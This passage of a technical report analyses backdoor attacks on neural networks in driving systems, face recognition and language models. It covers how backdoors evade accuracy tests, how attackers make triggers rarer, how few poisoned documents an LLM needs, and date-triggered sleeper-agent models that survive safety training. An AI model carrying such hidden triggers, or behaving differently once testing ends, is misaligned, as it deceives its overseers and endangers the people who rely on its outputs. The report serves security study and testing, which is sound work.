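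Bishop's method might even catch a backdoor in conventional code. If the attacker had written a branch that ran only when the trigger sticker appeared, that branch would never run during testing. Bishop allows for code that has never run by assuming that any fault in it could cause a failure every time the code runs.

A neural network has no such branch. Applying Bishop's formula to one is this report's own reasoning, not a published finding, but the result seems clear. An ordinary network runs the same multiplications and additions whether or not the sign has a sticker, and nearly every weight is used each time. *DeepXplore* (2017) reports that ten randomly chosen inputs were enough to run 100 per cent of the code in every network tested. The ratio r′ⱼ/rⱼ is therefore about 1 for every segment, and S is 1. Bishop's method would predict no change in the failure rate at a junction where the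 rate had actually risen to 90 per cent.

His formula fails here because it relies on an assumption he calls "open to challenge". He points out that a fault's failure rate can change even when its segment runs just as often, if the values that cause failures become more common. A planted sticker changes the numbers being multiplied, while the same multiplications still run.

Testers could count active neurons instead of lines of code. In *DeepXplore*, those ten inputs never activated more than 34 per cent of a network's neurons, so this measure at least varies. In *Fine-Pruning*, Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2018) found that simple backdoors used neurons that were dormant on ordinary inputs. They removed the least active neurons one at a time until accuracy on ordinary inputs had dropped by more than 4 per cent. This cut the backdoor's success rate from 99 per cent to zero in a face recognition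 network, and from 98 per cent to 35 per cent in a traffic sign network.

But using neuron counts to rescale a failure rate has two problems. First, many neurons were dormant or dispensable, and Liu and colleagues had to remove 68 to 82 per cent of the neurons in the layer they pruned before the backdoors stopped working. A network without a backdoor could also have many dormant neurons, so a tester who treated each one as untested code might get an alarming factor for any network. Second, Liu and colleagues also built a stronger attack that put the ordinary and the backdoor behaviour on the same neurons, so the counts could look normal even with the sticker in view.

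The mixture-of-experts model is probably the best case for Bishop's approach, because it does leave parts of the network unused. It contains many subnetworks, called experts, and a router picks a few of them for each word or piece of a word. In *BadMoE*, Wang, Pang and colleagues (2025) found the experts that a language model used least on a given task, searched for trigger words that would route the input to two of them, and trained those experts to help produce the attacker's answer. The backdoor worked more than 98 per cent of the time on most combinations of model and task they tried.

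A tester who counted how often each expert ran would see that these two had hardly been tested, and Bishop's formula would give a large factor if their use increased. This warning is valid, but it would also appear for a model without a backdoor, since every task leaves some experts mostly idle. The tester also can't simply delete the two experts. When Wang and colleagues did so, the backdoor disappeared but the model became much worse at unrelated tasks.

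### Accidental and planted faults of the same size

Suppose that, through an accident of training, one sign reader misreads stop signs that have a certain pattern of rust, which a car meets once in a trillion miles. Another reader has a backdoor triggered by a sticker, which a car meets by chance equally rarely. If the rust and the sticker cause a failure every time, the two faults add the same amount to p, and the owner could not learn from any amount of random testing which reader to worry about.

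The owner of the first reader can reasonably ignore the fault. A fleet that drove a billion miles a year would run into the rust about once in a thousand years. Bishop gives a more general reason for not worrying much about any single fault that has survived a lot of testing. If a fault causes a failure with probability λ on each test, the chance that it stays hidden for T tests and then causes a failure on the next one is

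λ(1 − λ)^T

If a fault causes a failure on a fraction λ of runs, the probability that it escapes T tests and then causes a failure on the next run is λ(1−λ)^T. This is small when λ is large, because the tests would probably have triggered the fault, and also when λ is small, because the fault rarely causes a failure. Whatever the value of λ, the probability is at most just under 1/(eT), which is about 1 in 80,000 after 30,000 tests. This bound holds only if the operational profile stays the same.

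Zhao, Huang and colleagues argue similarly about neural networks in *Detecting Operational Adversarial Examples for Reliable Deep Learning* (2021). They say testers waste effort on adversarial examples that will seldom or never occur in use, and should look for those that are relatively likely to occur. This is good advice for the rusty stop sign. The method of cells that Zhao and colleagues proposed the same year also prioritizes likely inputs, because it weights each cell by the operational profile.

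The same advice would lead a tester to skip the sticker. But how often cars meet it depends on how many the attacker puts up, not on q. The attacker can also choose where and when to put up stickers, and could target ten busy junctions on the same morning, whereas accidental failures at a rate of one in a trillion miles would be scattered over centuries.

Reliability engineers have a vocabulary that covers both cases. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*, by Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, treats faults, errors and failures as threats to both dependability and security. But the two readers have the same failure rate under the operational profile, because that rate doesn't reflect who knows about the fault.

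That can change after the reader is in service. Reese and colleagues report that models often pick up weaknesses by themselves from misleading patterns in their training data, such as pictures of cows that always have grass in the background. They call these weaknesses "natural Trojans" and warn that attackers may be able to exploit them just like planted ones. An attacker would first have to find the rust pattern, whereas the person who planted the sticker already knows the trigger. But once a photograph of the rusty sign is circulating with an explanation of what it does, anyone can reproduce the pattern with brown paint, and the thousand-year estimate no longer applies.

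## How do backdoored models score on ordinary tests?

The calculations so far assume that planting a backdoor does not change p₀, the failure rate on signs without the sticker. That assumption may be wrong, because a network uses the same weights for signs with and without the sticker. If learning the trigger made the network worse at ordinary signs, a standard accuracy test might reveal the tampering. Since 2017, researchers have tested the assumption by building backdoored models and scoring them on inputs with and without the trigger.

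### Digits and road signs

Gu and colleagues first tested networks that classify handwritten digits. One of their triggers was a single bright pixel in the bottom right corner of the image, a spot that was always dark in the originals. They trained 90 networks with this trigger, one for every way of mislabelling one digit as another. On ordinary digits, the worst of the 90 had an error rate 0.17 percentage points above an untampered network's, and some had slightly lower error rates than the untampered network. With the pixel present, every network gave the attacker's chosen digit more than 99.9 per cent of the time. Poisoning 10 per cent of the training images was enough for an attack to work, and poisoning more made the network less accurate on ordinary digits.

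In the road-sign tests, the untampered network classified 90.0 per cent of ordinary signs correctly, compared with 89.3 per cent for the network with the yellow-square trigger, 90.2 for the one with the flower and 87.1 for the one with the bomb. All three backdoored networks misread more than 90 per cent of the stop signs that carried their trigger. Accuracy on ordinary speed-limit signs fell much more than overall accuracy, from 88.3 per cent to 82.9 with the yellow square and to 76.3 with the bomb. A buyer who compared results for each type of sign with an untampered network's might well have become suspicious of the bomb version, but a buyer who has outsourced the training may have only a simpler in-house model for comparison.

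A sticker lowers accuracy somewhat even without a backdoor. When Gu and colleagues tested the untampered network with the yellow square, its accuracy fell from 90 to 82 per cent. A network they had trained to answer wrongly whenever the square appeared got only 1.3 per cent right.

Another experiment simulated a customer who downloads the backdoored American network and retrains part of it on Swedish signs. The customer's network classified 74.9 per cent of ordinary Swedish signs correctly, compared with 72.7 per cent for a network retrained from a clean one. When the signs carried the yellow square, the accuracy of the customer's network fell to 61.6 per cent. An attacker could strengthen the effect by amplifying the neurons that responded to the sticker. Multiplying their input weights by 20 lowered accuracy on stickered signs to 45.1 per cent, but it also lowered accuracy on ordinary signs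 to 68.3 per cent.

### Riders, cones and painted plates

More recent attacks on driving systems use triggers that would look normal on a road. In *BadDreamer*, Shuai, Xie and Zeng (2026) attacked a video world model, a network that predicts the next frames of a driving video so that a second network can plan the car's path. They inserted an oncoming delivery rider in a yellow helmet into the four frames the model saw, and left the rider out of the four frames it had to predict. The model learned that this rider disappears. When the rider appeared in testing, the model usually predicted an empty road, and the second network usually planned to drive on.

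Two other attacks targeted detectors that use LiDAR, a sensor that measures distances with laser pulses and produces a cloud of points. In *MIRAGE*, Parsons and Li (2026) added a dense cluster of points to one car in each of 16 training scenes and left all the labels correct. The detector learned to associate the cluster with cars and later mistook pedestrians and cyclists with the cluster for cars. In *MOBA*, Chaturvedi, Bagwe and colleagues (2025) coated a metal plate with titanium dioxide paint, which reflects laser light well, and disguised it as a "Baby on Board" sign. They trained detectors on simulated copies of the plate with false labels. When a car had the real plate in its rear window, the detectors drew far too small a box around the car or missed it.

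In *Towards Stealthy and Effective Backdoor Attacks on Lane Detection*, Liao, Cao and colleagues (2025) backdoored lane detectors by using an image generator to add traffic cones or small patches of mud to training pictures, a method they call DBALD. Detectors trained on these pictures lost the lanes, shifted them sideways or rotated them when the trigger was in view.

In *Backdoor Attacks on Fault Detection and Localization in Cyber-Physical Systems*, Jean and Kuniyilh (2026) attacked a network that detects voltage faults in a simulated electricity grid. Their trigger, a slight change to the sensor readings, makes the network classify a fault as normal operation.

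| Study and task | Trigger | Training data poisoned | Clean score, before → after | Attack success | How tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gu and colleagues, digits | One bright pixel | 10% was enough | 99.5% → at most 0.17 points lower | Over 99.9% | Digital |
| Gu and colleagues, road signs | Yellow square | Not given | 90.0% → 89.3% | 90% | Digital, plus one photograph |
| Shuai and colleagues, video prediction and planning | Rider in yellow helmet | 5% | Path error 37.2 → 33.8 (lower is better) | 92.5% rider erased; 86.2% erased and unsafe path | Digital |
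| Parsons and Li, LiDAR detection | Cluster of points | 0.5% | 63.6 → 57.5 | 73% | Digital |
| Chaturvedi and colleagues, LiDAR detection | Painted plate | 15% | Not given → about 90 | 90–96% | Physical, about 500 recordings |
| Liao and colleagues, lanes (LaneATT detector) | Mud | 10% | 75.0% → 74.2% | 76% | Digital |
| Liao and colleagues, lanes (ADNet detector) | Mud | 10% | 85.5% → 82.4% | 67% | Digital |
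| Jean and Kuniyilh, grid faults | Altered sensor readings | 10–40% | 87% → 84% | Not given as a rate | Simulated |

The clean scores for the LiDAR detectors are mean average precision, a standard measure for object detection on which 100 is perfect.

### When clean performance fell

Most of these models did slightly worse on ordinary tests. The best evidence comes from Liao and colleagues, who compared five attack methods on four lane detectors and two sets of road images. All 40 poisoned detectors scored below the untampered detector of the same design, by 0.05 to 11 percentage points. Each of the eight pairings of design and image set had one untampered detector and five poisoned ones. If backdoors didn't affect scores, the untampered detector would come first in about one pairing in six, and the chance of it coming first in all eight would be about one in 1.7 million. The poisoning therefore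 did some damage, unless the untampered detectors were trained more carefully.

The poisoned ADNet lane detector lost three points of accuracy, but at 82.4 per cent it still beat the untampered versions of the other three designs, which scored between 69.8 and 79.0 on the same images. A buyer comparing it with those three on accuracy alone would have chosen the detector with the backdoor.

The six-point fall in the LiDAR experiment is harder to interpret. Parsons and Li attribute nearly all of it to the brief retraining that the attack required, because a detector retrained with a random cluster of points lost even more, 7.7 points. But that detector also learned from poisoned scenes, so the comparison shows only that the designed cluster lowers the score no more than a random one. To measure the effect of poisoning itself, they would need a third detector with the same retraining on clean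 scenes. The random cluster also made the detector label pedestrians and cyclists as cars 42 per cent of the time, so the trigger's design accounts for only part of the 73 per cent.

The poisoned video model improved on both clean measures that Shuai and colleagues report, picture quality and path error. A backdoor is unlikely to make a model better at predicting traffic, so the improvement more likely comes from ordinary variation between training runs. Variation of that size could also hide a small loss.

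Their clean scores may also have hidden a specific weakness. The poisoned model erased a rider in blue clothes from 34 per cent of its predictions and a yellow bicycle from 40 per cent, although neither was the trigger. The untampered model erased even the yellow-helmeted rider only 19 per cent of the time. A test with many cyclists might have revealed this weakness, but an average over all kinds of driving did not.

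### Language models

Developers train language models largely on text from the public web, where an attacker can publish documents. Earlier studies assumed that the attacker would control a fixed percentage of this text. For a large model, even 0.1 per cent is too many documents for an attacker to publish in practice.

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, found that the number of poisoned documents matters much more than their percentage of the training data. They trained 72 models from scratch, ranging from 600 million to 13 billion parameters (adjustable weights), and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text. Each poisoned document began with ordinary prose, followed by a trigger phrase and then gibberish.

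Models of every size learned to produce gibberish after the trigger phrase when their training text included 250 poisoned documents, but the attack failed with 100. The largest models were trained on more than twenty times as much clean text as the smallest, but this did not protect them. For a 13-billion-parameter model, the 250 documents made up 0.00016 per cent of the training text.

Souly and colleagues saw the same pattern when they fine-tuned finished models, or briefly trained them further. They taught Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger phrase followed. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 had little effect on how many poisoned examples the attack needed.

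One study tested a 6.9-billion-parameter model with a backdoor that made it switch from English to German. Its scores on eight standard benchmarks differed from the original model's by between −1.0 and +0.6 percentage points, with no clear direction. Only 5 of its 143,000 training batches had been poisoned, so it is not surprising that the rest of its behaviour hardly changed.

These experiments did not test whether backdoors from the first stage of training would survive the later stages that turn a raw model into an assistant. They did find that further training on clean data weakened backdoors, slowly in some cases and almost completely in others. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) partly answers the question for models that write computer commands. With 0.1 per cent of the training text poisoned, backdoors in models of 1.7 and 4 billion parameters survived a clean version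 of the later stages, though one of the two ways of writing the poisoned text worked much less well. *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (2026) likewise found that survival depends on how the attacker trains the backdoor.

After the first stage, the poisoned 4-billion-parameter models in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* averaged 58.5 per cent on ordinary benchmarks, compared with 58.3 per cent for unpoisoned models. This is better evidence than most of the driving results because the average covers two triggers, two ways of writing the poison and three training runs of each. On prompts without the trigger, the poisoned models produced the attacker's output at most 6 times in 10,000.

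### Were the tests large enough?

When two models get similar scores, the backdoor may have done no damage, or the test may have been too short to measure it. One of the experiments by Souly and colleagues shows how much room a short test leaves. They fine-tuned one copy of Llama on 1,000 examples, 100 of them poisoned, and another on 1,000 clean examples. The poisoned copy complied with 96 per cent of harmful requests that included the trigger and refused all of those that did not. They then gave each copy, and the original model, 100 questions from each of three benchmarks:

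| Benchmark (100 questions) | Original model | Fine-tuned, no poison | Fine-tuned, poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy (school science) | 95% | 50% | 75% |
| ARC-Challenge (harder school science) | 84% | 41% | 54% |
| PIQA (everyday physical reasoning) | 76% | 58% | 69% |

Fine-tuning hurt both copies, partly because they had got out of the habit of answering with the letter of a multiple-choice option. To isolate the effect of the poison, the two fine-tuned copies have to be compared with each other. On ARC-Challenge the poisoned copy did 13 points better. The standard error of that difference is

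√(0.41 × 0.59/100 + 0.54 × 0.46/100) ≈ 0.070

A 95 per cent confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, which here is from about −1 to +27 points. Even a gap of 13 points is therefore compatible with no difference, and a test of this length is unlikely to detect a loss of one or two points. Both copies answered the same questions, so comparing them question by question could narrow the interval, but probably not enough to detect a loss that small.

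The same formula gives the length of test that a small drop requires. If both models have an accuracy of about a, the margin of error shrinks to the size of a drop d when each model answers about

n ≈ 7.7 · a(1 − a) / d²

questions. Even then, the tester has only about an even chance of getting an interval that excludes zero.

Detecting the yellow-square backdoor's effect, a drop in accuracy from 90.0 to 89.3 per cent, would take about 14,000 test signs for each network. Gu and colleagues had only 8,612 images in total, including the training images, so their test could not distinguish a loss of 0.7 points from no loss. About 80 speed-limit signs would have been enough to detect the 12-point fall in speed-limit accuracy with the bomb trigger.

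It takes about 1,100 test cases per model to distinguish the three-point fall in the electricity grid study from chance. Jean and Kuniyilh give the size of their test set only as a share of their data, between 10 and 30 per cent, so it is unclear whether their fall is more than chance.

One of the two image collections that Liao and colleagues used has 34,000 test images. If each image counts as one right or wrong answer, the margin of error is about 0.65 points, just small enough to detect the LaneATT detector's loss of 0.8. The other collection has 2,700 test images and a margin of nearly one point for the best detectors, one of which lost only 0.14, too little to detect. Both margins would be wider if many of the images showed the same stretch of road. All 40 results go in the same direction, which is more convincing than any one of them.

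These intervals account for chance in the choice of test questions but not in training. Two networks without backdoors, trained with the same design and data, usually differ slightly in accuracy because training involves random choices. Parsons and Li trained each of their detectors once, so they cannot tell how much of a six-point change might be due to this randomness.

Small samples also make the attack success rates imprecise. Shuai and colleagues measured clean performance on 6,019 validation video clips, but for the model with 5 per cent poisoning they list only 28 validation clips with the trigger. If their success rate of about 92 per cent comes from those 28 clips, its 95 per cent confidence interval runs from roughly 77 to 98 per cent. This uncertainty matters less, because even the lower rate would be high enough for an attacker.

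### Triggers in the physical world

Most of these success rates come from triggers that researchers added digitally to recorded data. Backdoors usually respond less reliably to real objects, whose appearance changes with distance, angle and light.

Gu and colleagues did one physical test, putting a yellow Post-it note on a stop sign near their office. The network classified it as a speed-limit sign with 95 per cent confidence. Liao and colleagues took 100 photographs of real traffic cones on four closed roads, by day and by night. The attack, meant to shift the lanes sideways, succeeded 57 per cent of the time, falling to between 45 and 49 per cent when they added artificial rain, blur or obstructions to the photographs. The same kind of attack succeeded 74 per cent of the time with computer-generated mud, but they did not test it with real mud.

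The painted plate did best outdoors. Chaturvedi and colleagues recorded it on a vehicle at various distances and angles, and their attack had a success rate of 90 to 96 per cent on four detectors, including one that combined LiDAR with a camera. For the attack that shrinks the box around a car, they define success by how much smaller the box becomes, so these figures are not exactly the share of cars affected. The result also depended heavily on the material. On the combined detector, success was 37 per cent with an aluminium plate and about 50 per cent with paper versions. Poisoning 5 per cent of the training data instead of 15 reduced success to 65 per cent on that detector and 70 per cent on another.

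A trigger that works less often outdoors is still a serious risk to the owner of a fleet. At the junction in the earlier example, which 2,000 cars pass every day, a trigger that worked 57 per cent of the time would work on more than 1,100 cars a day.

It is unclear what would happen next, because none of these driving experiments let the backdoored network control a moving car. Shuai and colleagues came closest by checking whether the planned path continued towards the rider, but they did not measure collisions. A real car would receive new frames as it approached, and one correct prediction might come in time for it to brake. Other sensors might also detect the rider. But if a car drifts after one bad lane reading, its next frame shows the road from a worse angle, which could make the error grow.

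Most of the models were also fairly small, and several studies tried only one or two designs. The largest language model that Souly and colleagues trained from scratch had 13 billion parameters, probably far fewer than the leading commercial models have. They also planted backdoors in GPT-3.5 Turbo, an older commercial model from OpenAI, but only by fine-tuning it. This took more poisoned examples than it did for Llama, and they could not determine why. Among the models they trained from scratch, the larger ones needed no more poisoned examples than the smaller ones. But they did not study more complicated backdoors, such as one that makes an AI agent take harmful actions only in certain situations. Those might need more poisoned examples and might reduce performance on clean inputs more.

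## Can ordinary use set the trigger off?

The calculations so far assumed a sticker that a car meets by chance once in a trillion miles, and their results depend heavily on that figure. If cars met the trigger once in 10,000 miles, they would have met it about 27,000 times in Waymo's 271 million miles. A backdoor that worked nine times in ten would then have caused more than 24,000 failures. Several triggers that researchers have tried on driving systems look more like this common kind than the rare sticker.

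### Everyday objects as triggers

The attacks in the previous section used cones, mud, a rider in a yellow helmet and a painted plate that looked like a "Baby on Board" sign. *Physical Backdoor Attack can Jeopardize Driving with Vision-Large-Language Models* (2024) uses everyday objects such as a football, which an attacker only has to place in the street. *Natural Reflection Backdoor Attack on Vision Language Model for Autonomous Driving* (2025) uses reflections. A survey, *Emerging Threats in Deep Learning-Based Autonomous Driving* (2022), describes a backdoor by Ding and colleagues at Nanjing University that made a network mistake red lights for green in rain.

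Attackers have a practical reason to choose such things. Reese and colleagues point out that an outsider can seldom alter the signal between a sensor and the network, so the trigger has to be something that can exist in the world. They built an example in a simple grid game where an agent has to reach a goal without stepping on lava. If the agent saw five lava squares in the shape of a cross, it walked into them. The game placed lava at random, so a cross could form by accident. This was unlikely enough that the researchers generated extra scenes with crosses to train the agent in a reasonable time.

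Rain would be a poor trigger for an attacker who wanted to stay hidden. Suppose it is raining at one sign in twenty, and the backdoor makes the sign reader fail nine times in ten when it rains. The failure rate under the operational profile would be about 4.5 per cent, and a test on 30,000 signs would produce about 1,350 failures. The attack could go undetected only if the testers never drove in the rain.

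Han and colleagues (2022), in *Physical Backdoor Attacks to Lane Detection Systems in Autonomous Driving*, used a rarer trigger, a pair of traffic cones that was meant to activate the backdoor only if both the shape and the position were right. They searched common traffic datasets and found no such arrangement. But such a search can't show that a trigger is rare enough for a large fleet never to encounter it. If they had checked 100,000 unrelated road scenes, the 3/n rule would still allow the arrangement to appear in up to 3 of every 100,000 scenes. At that rate, cars that pass a new scene every tenth of a mile could encounter it about once every 3,300 miles, or 81,000 times in 271 million miles.

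The "Baby on Board" plate is harder to judge. Many family cars have a real sign like it, but the LiDAR detectors responded to the plate's reflective paint, and an ordinary plastic sign may reflect a laser quite differently. But Chaturvedi and colleagues found that paper versions set the backdoor off about half the time on one detector, so some ordinary signs might too.

### False activations in face recognition

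A false activation is the backdoor going off on an input in which nobody placed the trigger. Its rate under the operational profile is

f = Σ P(x), summed over every ordinary input x that sets the backdoor off.

In the earlier formula for p, the backdoor term q · s covers only chance appearances of the trigger itself. Objects that resemble the trigger may also set off the backdoor, so f can be much larger than q · s.

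Wenger and colleagues (2020), in *Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Learning Systems in the Physical World*, trained networks to recognise the faces of ten people and to mistake anyone wearing the trigger for a person the attacker chose. The trigger was a bandana in some networks and sunglasses in others. The researchers then photographed people wearing 26 common accessories, including hats, scarves, masks and jewellery.

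More than half of these accessories set off the bandana backdoor over 50 per cent of the time, and hats and headbands were among those that set it off most often. At an office door with 1,000 entries a day, 50 of them by people in hats, such a network might identify 25 people a day as the same wrong person. Wenger and colleagues think such errors could make an owner suspicious even before the network goes into use.

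The sunglasses backdoor was more precise. The 26 accessories set it off 20 per cent of the time on average, and only one of 15 other pairs of sunglasses ever did. Wenger and colleagues traced this to the clean training data, in which three of the ten people wore glasses, so the network had been trained on glasses with correct labels. When they removed those three people and trained new networks, all 15 pairs of sunglasses set off the backdoor every time, and the average for the other accessories rose above 50 per cent.

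A trigger's false activation rate therefore depends on both the trigger and the rest of the network's training data. A sign reader trained on many correctly labeled dirty and stickered signs would probably have a more precise backdoor than one trained only on clean signs. This is awkward for the buyer, because varied training data is usually a sign of quality.

### Why robust triggers go off more often

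An attacker who wants to fool a moving car needs a trigger that works at different distances and angles and in different light. *Towards Robust Physical-world Backdoor Attacks on Lane Detection* (2024) criticises earlier attacks for assuming a fixed viewpoint and fixed conditions, and presents an attack designed to work when both change. Liao and colleagues' outdoor test used two types of cone, different in shape and colour, in varied positions. A lane detector that responds to both types in many positions would presumably also respond to some ordinary roadworks.

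Reese and colleagues analyze this problem theoretically. An attacker would ideally want a tampered model to differ from an untampered one only on inputs with the trigger. In practice it also differs on some inputs without the trigger, which Reese and colleagues call side-effect inputs. Some of these are false activations, and others are ordinary mistakes that the poisoned training introduced, like those that slightly lowered the accuracy of Liao and colleagues' lane detectors. A robust trigger adds to the difference because slightly altered versions of it also activate the backdoor.

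The gap between the two models is measured as a total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. Side effects and robustness both widen the gap, and a wider gap makes the backdoor easier to detect.

False activation rates in driving experiments look low, but the tests are small. Wang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Backdoor Attack on VLMs for Autonomous Driving*, attacked a model that answers questions about road scenes. Their trigger combined graffiti on a wall with a question in a different language, such as Chinese instead of English. They compared it with three older kinds of trigger and with each half of their own. Their percentages fit three test runs of 195, 190 and 180 clean cases, or 565 in all, which gives these counts for the smaller of their two models:

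| Trigger | Average attack success | False activations in 565 clean cases |
|---|---|---|
| Patch on the image | 28% | 7 |
| Faint picture blended over the whole image | 82% | 9 |
| Invisible pattern | 53% | 3 |
| Graffiti only | 30% | 5 |
| Other language only | 85% | 2 |
| Graffiti and other language | 87% | 1 |

The difference between two false activations and one could easily be chance, so it is weak evidence for Wang and colleagues' claim that the graffiti filters them out. The larger model had none with the combined trigger. If it faced the same number of clean cases, the 3/n rule puts its false activation rate at no more than about 0.5 per cent. At two inputs a mile, that rate would mean one false activation every 100 miles. These results show that the backdoor doesn't go off constantly, but they can't distinguish once in 1,000 miles from once in a trillion.

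### Making a trigger more exact

Attackers can reduce false activations by making the network more particular. Suppose one sign in 100 has some kind of sticker, so that a car meets one every 50 miles. Each feature that the trigger requires, such as its colour or position, rules out 99 in 100 ordinary stickers. The attacker's own sticker shows each feature clearly to the camera nine times in ten. If the features are independent, the trade-off looks like this:

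| Features required | Miles between chance matches | Expected matches in 271 million miles | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5,000 | 54,000 | 90% |
| 2 | 500,000 | 540 | 81% |
| 4 | 5 billion | 0.05 | 66% |
| 6 | 50 trillion | 0.000005 | 53% |

Requiring four features instead of one makes chance matches a million times rarer but lowers the attacker's success rate by only about a quarter. These figures are invented, and real features are not independent, since a yellow sticker is more likely than most to be a square Post-it note. But the general pattern should hold, because the attacker tries to match every feature and an ordinary sticker matches them only by luck.

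*FIGhost* (2025) gives a real example of a trigger that is very rare but also fragile. The trigger is fluorescent ink on a traffic sign, lit by an ultraviolet lamp. Few drivers will ever pass a sign lit like that by accident. But the attack may fail if the lamp is more than 20 metres from the sign, so the attacker has to hide one nearby.

For text, extra conditions may add almost no work for the attacker, because anyone can type a word exactly. *Defending Against Stealthy Backdoor Attacks* (2022) describes an earlier attack on language models that works only if the input contains all of several trigger words. The attack's designers also trained the model on sentences containing all but one of the words and left their labels unchanged. If each of three words appears in one ordinary message in 10,000, independently of the others, all three appear together in one message in a trillion.

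However, a string of unrelated words looks odd to anyone who reads the message. Reese and colleagues found that common phrases are less conspicuous as triggers, but people also use them innocently. Unusual phrases can cause trouble too. One of their triggers, "mercury laboratory thermometer", appeared so often in training that the model would complete it whenever a prompt ended in "mercury". An ordinary user could have noticed this without typing the full trigger.

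Wenger and colleagues tried to make their bandana backdoor more exact by adding correctly labelled photographs of people in five other bandanas. This greatly reduced the false activations but didn't eliminate them. *BELT* (Qiu, Sun and colleagues, 2023) developed the same idea further. Each experiment used two sets of poisoned images. One set had the attacker's label and the full trigger, and the other had the correct label and a trigger with a random 20 per cent missing. This taught the network to ignore near misses. The method only requires the attacker to tamper with the training data.

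To measure the effect, Qiu and colleagues searched for the most distorted version of the trigger that still worked. If its distance from the original is δ, the greatest possible distance is δ_b, and the trigger consists of N numbers between 0 and 1, they define the backdoor's exclusivity as

1 − (δ/δ_b)^√N

A score of 0 means even the most distorted version triggers the backdoor, and a score near 100 per cent means almost only the original does. On German traffic signs, the ordinary patch trigger scored 0 and the improved one scored 84 per cent, or 89 per cent when the attacker also controlled the training process. The attack still succeeded almost every time, and accuracy on clean signs was slightly higher than an untampered network's.

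The score makes the improvement look larger than it was. On a set of small photographs, exclusivity rose from 0 to 87 per cent, but the largest distortion that still worked fell only 18 per cent, from 7.76 to 6.36. The score rises so much because a colour patch of 6 by 6 pixels consists of 108 numbers, and the formula raises the ratio of the two distortions to roughly the tenth power. The score also doesn't measure how often a camera would encounter any of these distorted patches, so it can't replace a measurement of f.

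Qiu and colleagues warn that too much exclusivity makes a trigger fragile. In their own test, though, random noise in the images lowered accuracy on clean photographs from 95 to 70 per cent but attack success only from nearly 100 to 91 per cent. *What Response Marginals Miss* (Hwang and Seok, 2026) describes another method, GRASP, that narrows the range of working variants without weakening the planted trigger much.

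### Patterns that look nothing like the trigger

A backdoor can also respond to patterns that clearly differ from its trigger. In *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor*, Abad, Franch and colleagues (2026) compared a network's internal activity on the same images with and without the trigger. They used the average difference to estimate the direction in which the trigger pushes that activity. They then adjusted the pixels of clean images in small steps until the activity moved in that direction and the network gave the attacker's label.

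The resulting patterns looked different from the planted trigger but set off the same backdoor. They often worked more than 90 per cent of the time even after defences had made the planted trigger useless. Abad and colleagues compare a backdoor to a hash function, which turns many possible inputs into a few outputs. Cryptographers design hash functions so that nobody can find two inputs with the same output, but backdoors have no such protection.

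This makes a backdoor harder to remove, but it probably makes little difference to chance activations. There may be an enormous number of these patterns, but f depends on how probable they are in use. Abad and colleagues found theirs by using the network's weights to tune the pixels. Dirt or camera noise would have to produce one by accident, and Abad and colleagues assume that most small random changes don't alter how a clean image is classified.

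### Would anyone notice?

Even when a car meets the trigger, someone still has to notice the failure and recognise it as unusual. Over 271 million miles, the invented sign reader would make about 325,000 ordinary mistakes. A sticker that turned up once every 10,000 miles would add 24,000 more, raising the failure rate from 6 to about 6.5 in 10,000. An analyst who saw only the rate would probably not suspect anything.

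Looking at the failures themselves would work much better. About 7 per cent of them would show the same sticker, so an analyst who checked 100 random failures would expect to see it seven times. But if the sticker turned up once in 10 million miles, it would cause only about 24 failures, or one in every 13,500. The analyst would have to go through thousands of photographs to have much chance of seeing it once, and one sighting wouldn't be enough to reveal a pattern.

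That assumes a record of every mistake, which few operators would have. A car that misreads a sign often carries on without harm, and nobody labels the recording. Suppose one misreading in 1,000 leads to a report. About 24 of some 350 reports would then involve the more common sticker. Most likely none would involve the rarer one, even though cars had encountered it 27 times.

A single report also has an innocent explanation. According to Reese and colleagues, a consistent misclassification may come from a backdoor or from poor training, and it can be difficult to tell which. Ordinary misclassifications caused many false alarms in their programme, even though the teams could examine the whole model. An analyst with one photograph of a misread stop sign might reasonably conclude that stickers confuse the sign classifier, since even the untampered network of Gu and colleagues did worse on signs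 with a yellow square.

An analyst who suspects the sticker can easily test it by putting copies on 20 other stop signs. If the untampered reader got about 80 per cent of signs with the sticker right, it would read around 16 of the 20 correctly, while a reader with a backdoor that works nine times in ten would read about two correctly.

### Triggers that appear only after testing

The rain backdoor would survive testing if the testers worked in a desert. Rain would then be common in use but absent from the tests, so neither 30,000 tests nor 30 billion would reveal the backdoor. The earlier rule for carrying a failure rate over to a new profile gives no bound either, because the trigger is infinitely more likely in use than it was in testing.

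A date is the simplest trigger of this kind, because every system in service will reach it. A place could also work if the company tests in one country and sells in another. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, a question in another language alone set off one version of the backdoor in the larger model 95 per cent of the time. A company that tested such a model only in English might see nothing wrong until customers asked questions in Chinese.

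Preparing a model for release can be the trigger. Qiu and colleagues mention backdoors that exploit quantisation, which compresses a network by storing its weights less precisely so that it can run on a phone or a car's computer. A buyer who tests the full network before compressing it learns little about the version that customers receive.

An attacker can build a trigger only from information the component receives. A sign reader that receives only camera images has no clock, so a date trigger would need something visible, such as a new sign design. Language models often receive more information about the date, because many applications put it in the model's instructions and users paste in the day's news.

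Hubinger, Denison and colleagues showed in *Sleeper Agents* (2024) that a language model could learn a date trigger. They trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when it gave the year as 2024. Someone who tested such a model in 2023 with the correct date would never have seen the flaws, but changing the year in the prompt to 2024 would have revealed them.

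The researchers then applied the safety training methods of the time, and the backdoors survived, most persistently in the largest models. One method was to search for prompts that produced the bad behaviour and train the model not to respond to them that way. In a related set of models, this training taught the models to recognise the real trigger more exactly, which left fewer false activations for a tester to find. The near misses in *BELT* had much the same effect, but here the defenders supplied them.

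*Future Events as Backdoor Triggers* (Price, Panickssery and colleagues, 2024) trained models to misbehave when given news headlines from after their training data ended. A tester can't collect real headlines from next year, but invented ones might work. Further training on harmless examples removed these backdoors more easily than it removed simpler ones, though the difference was smaller in the larger model. Both studies are now two years old and used much weaker models than today's.

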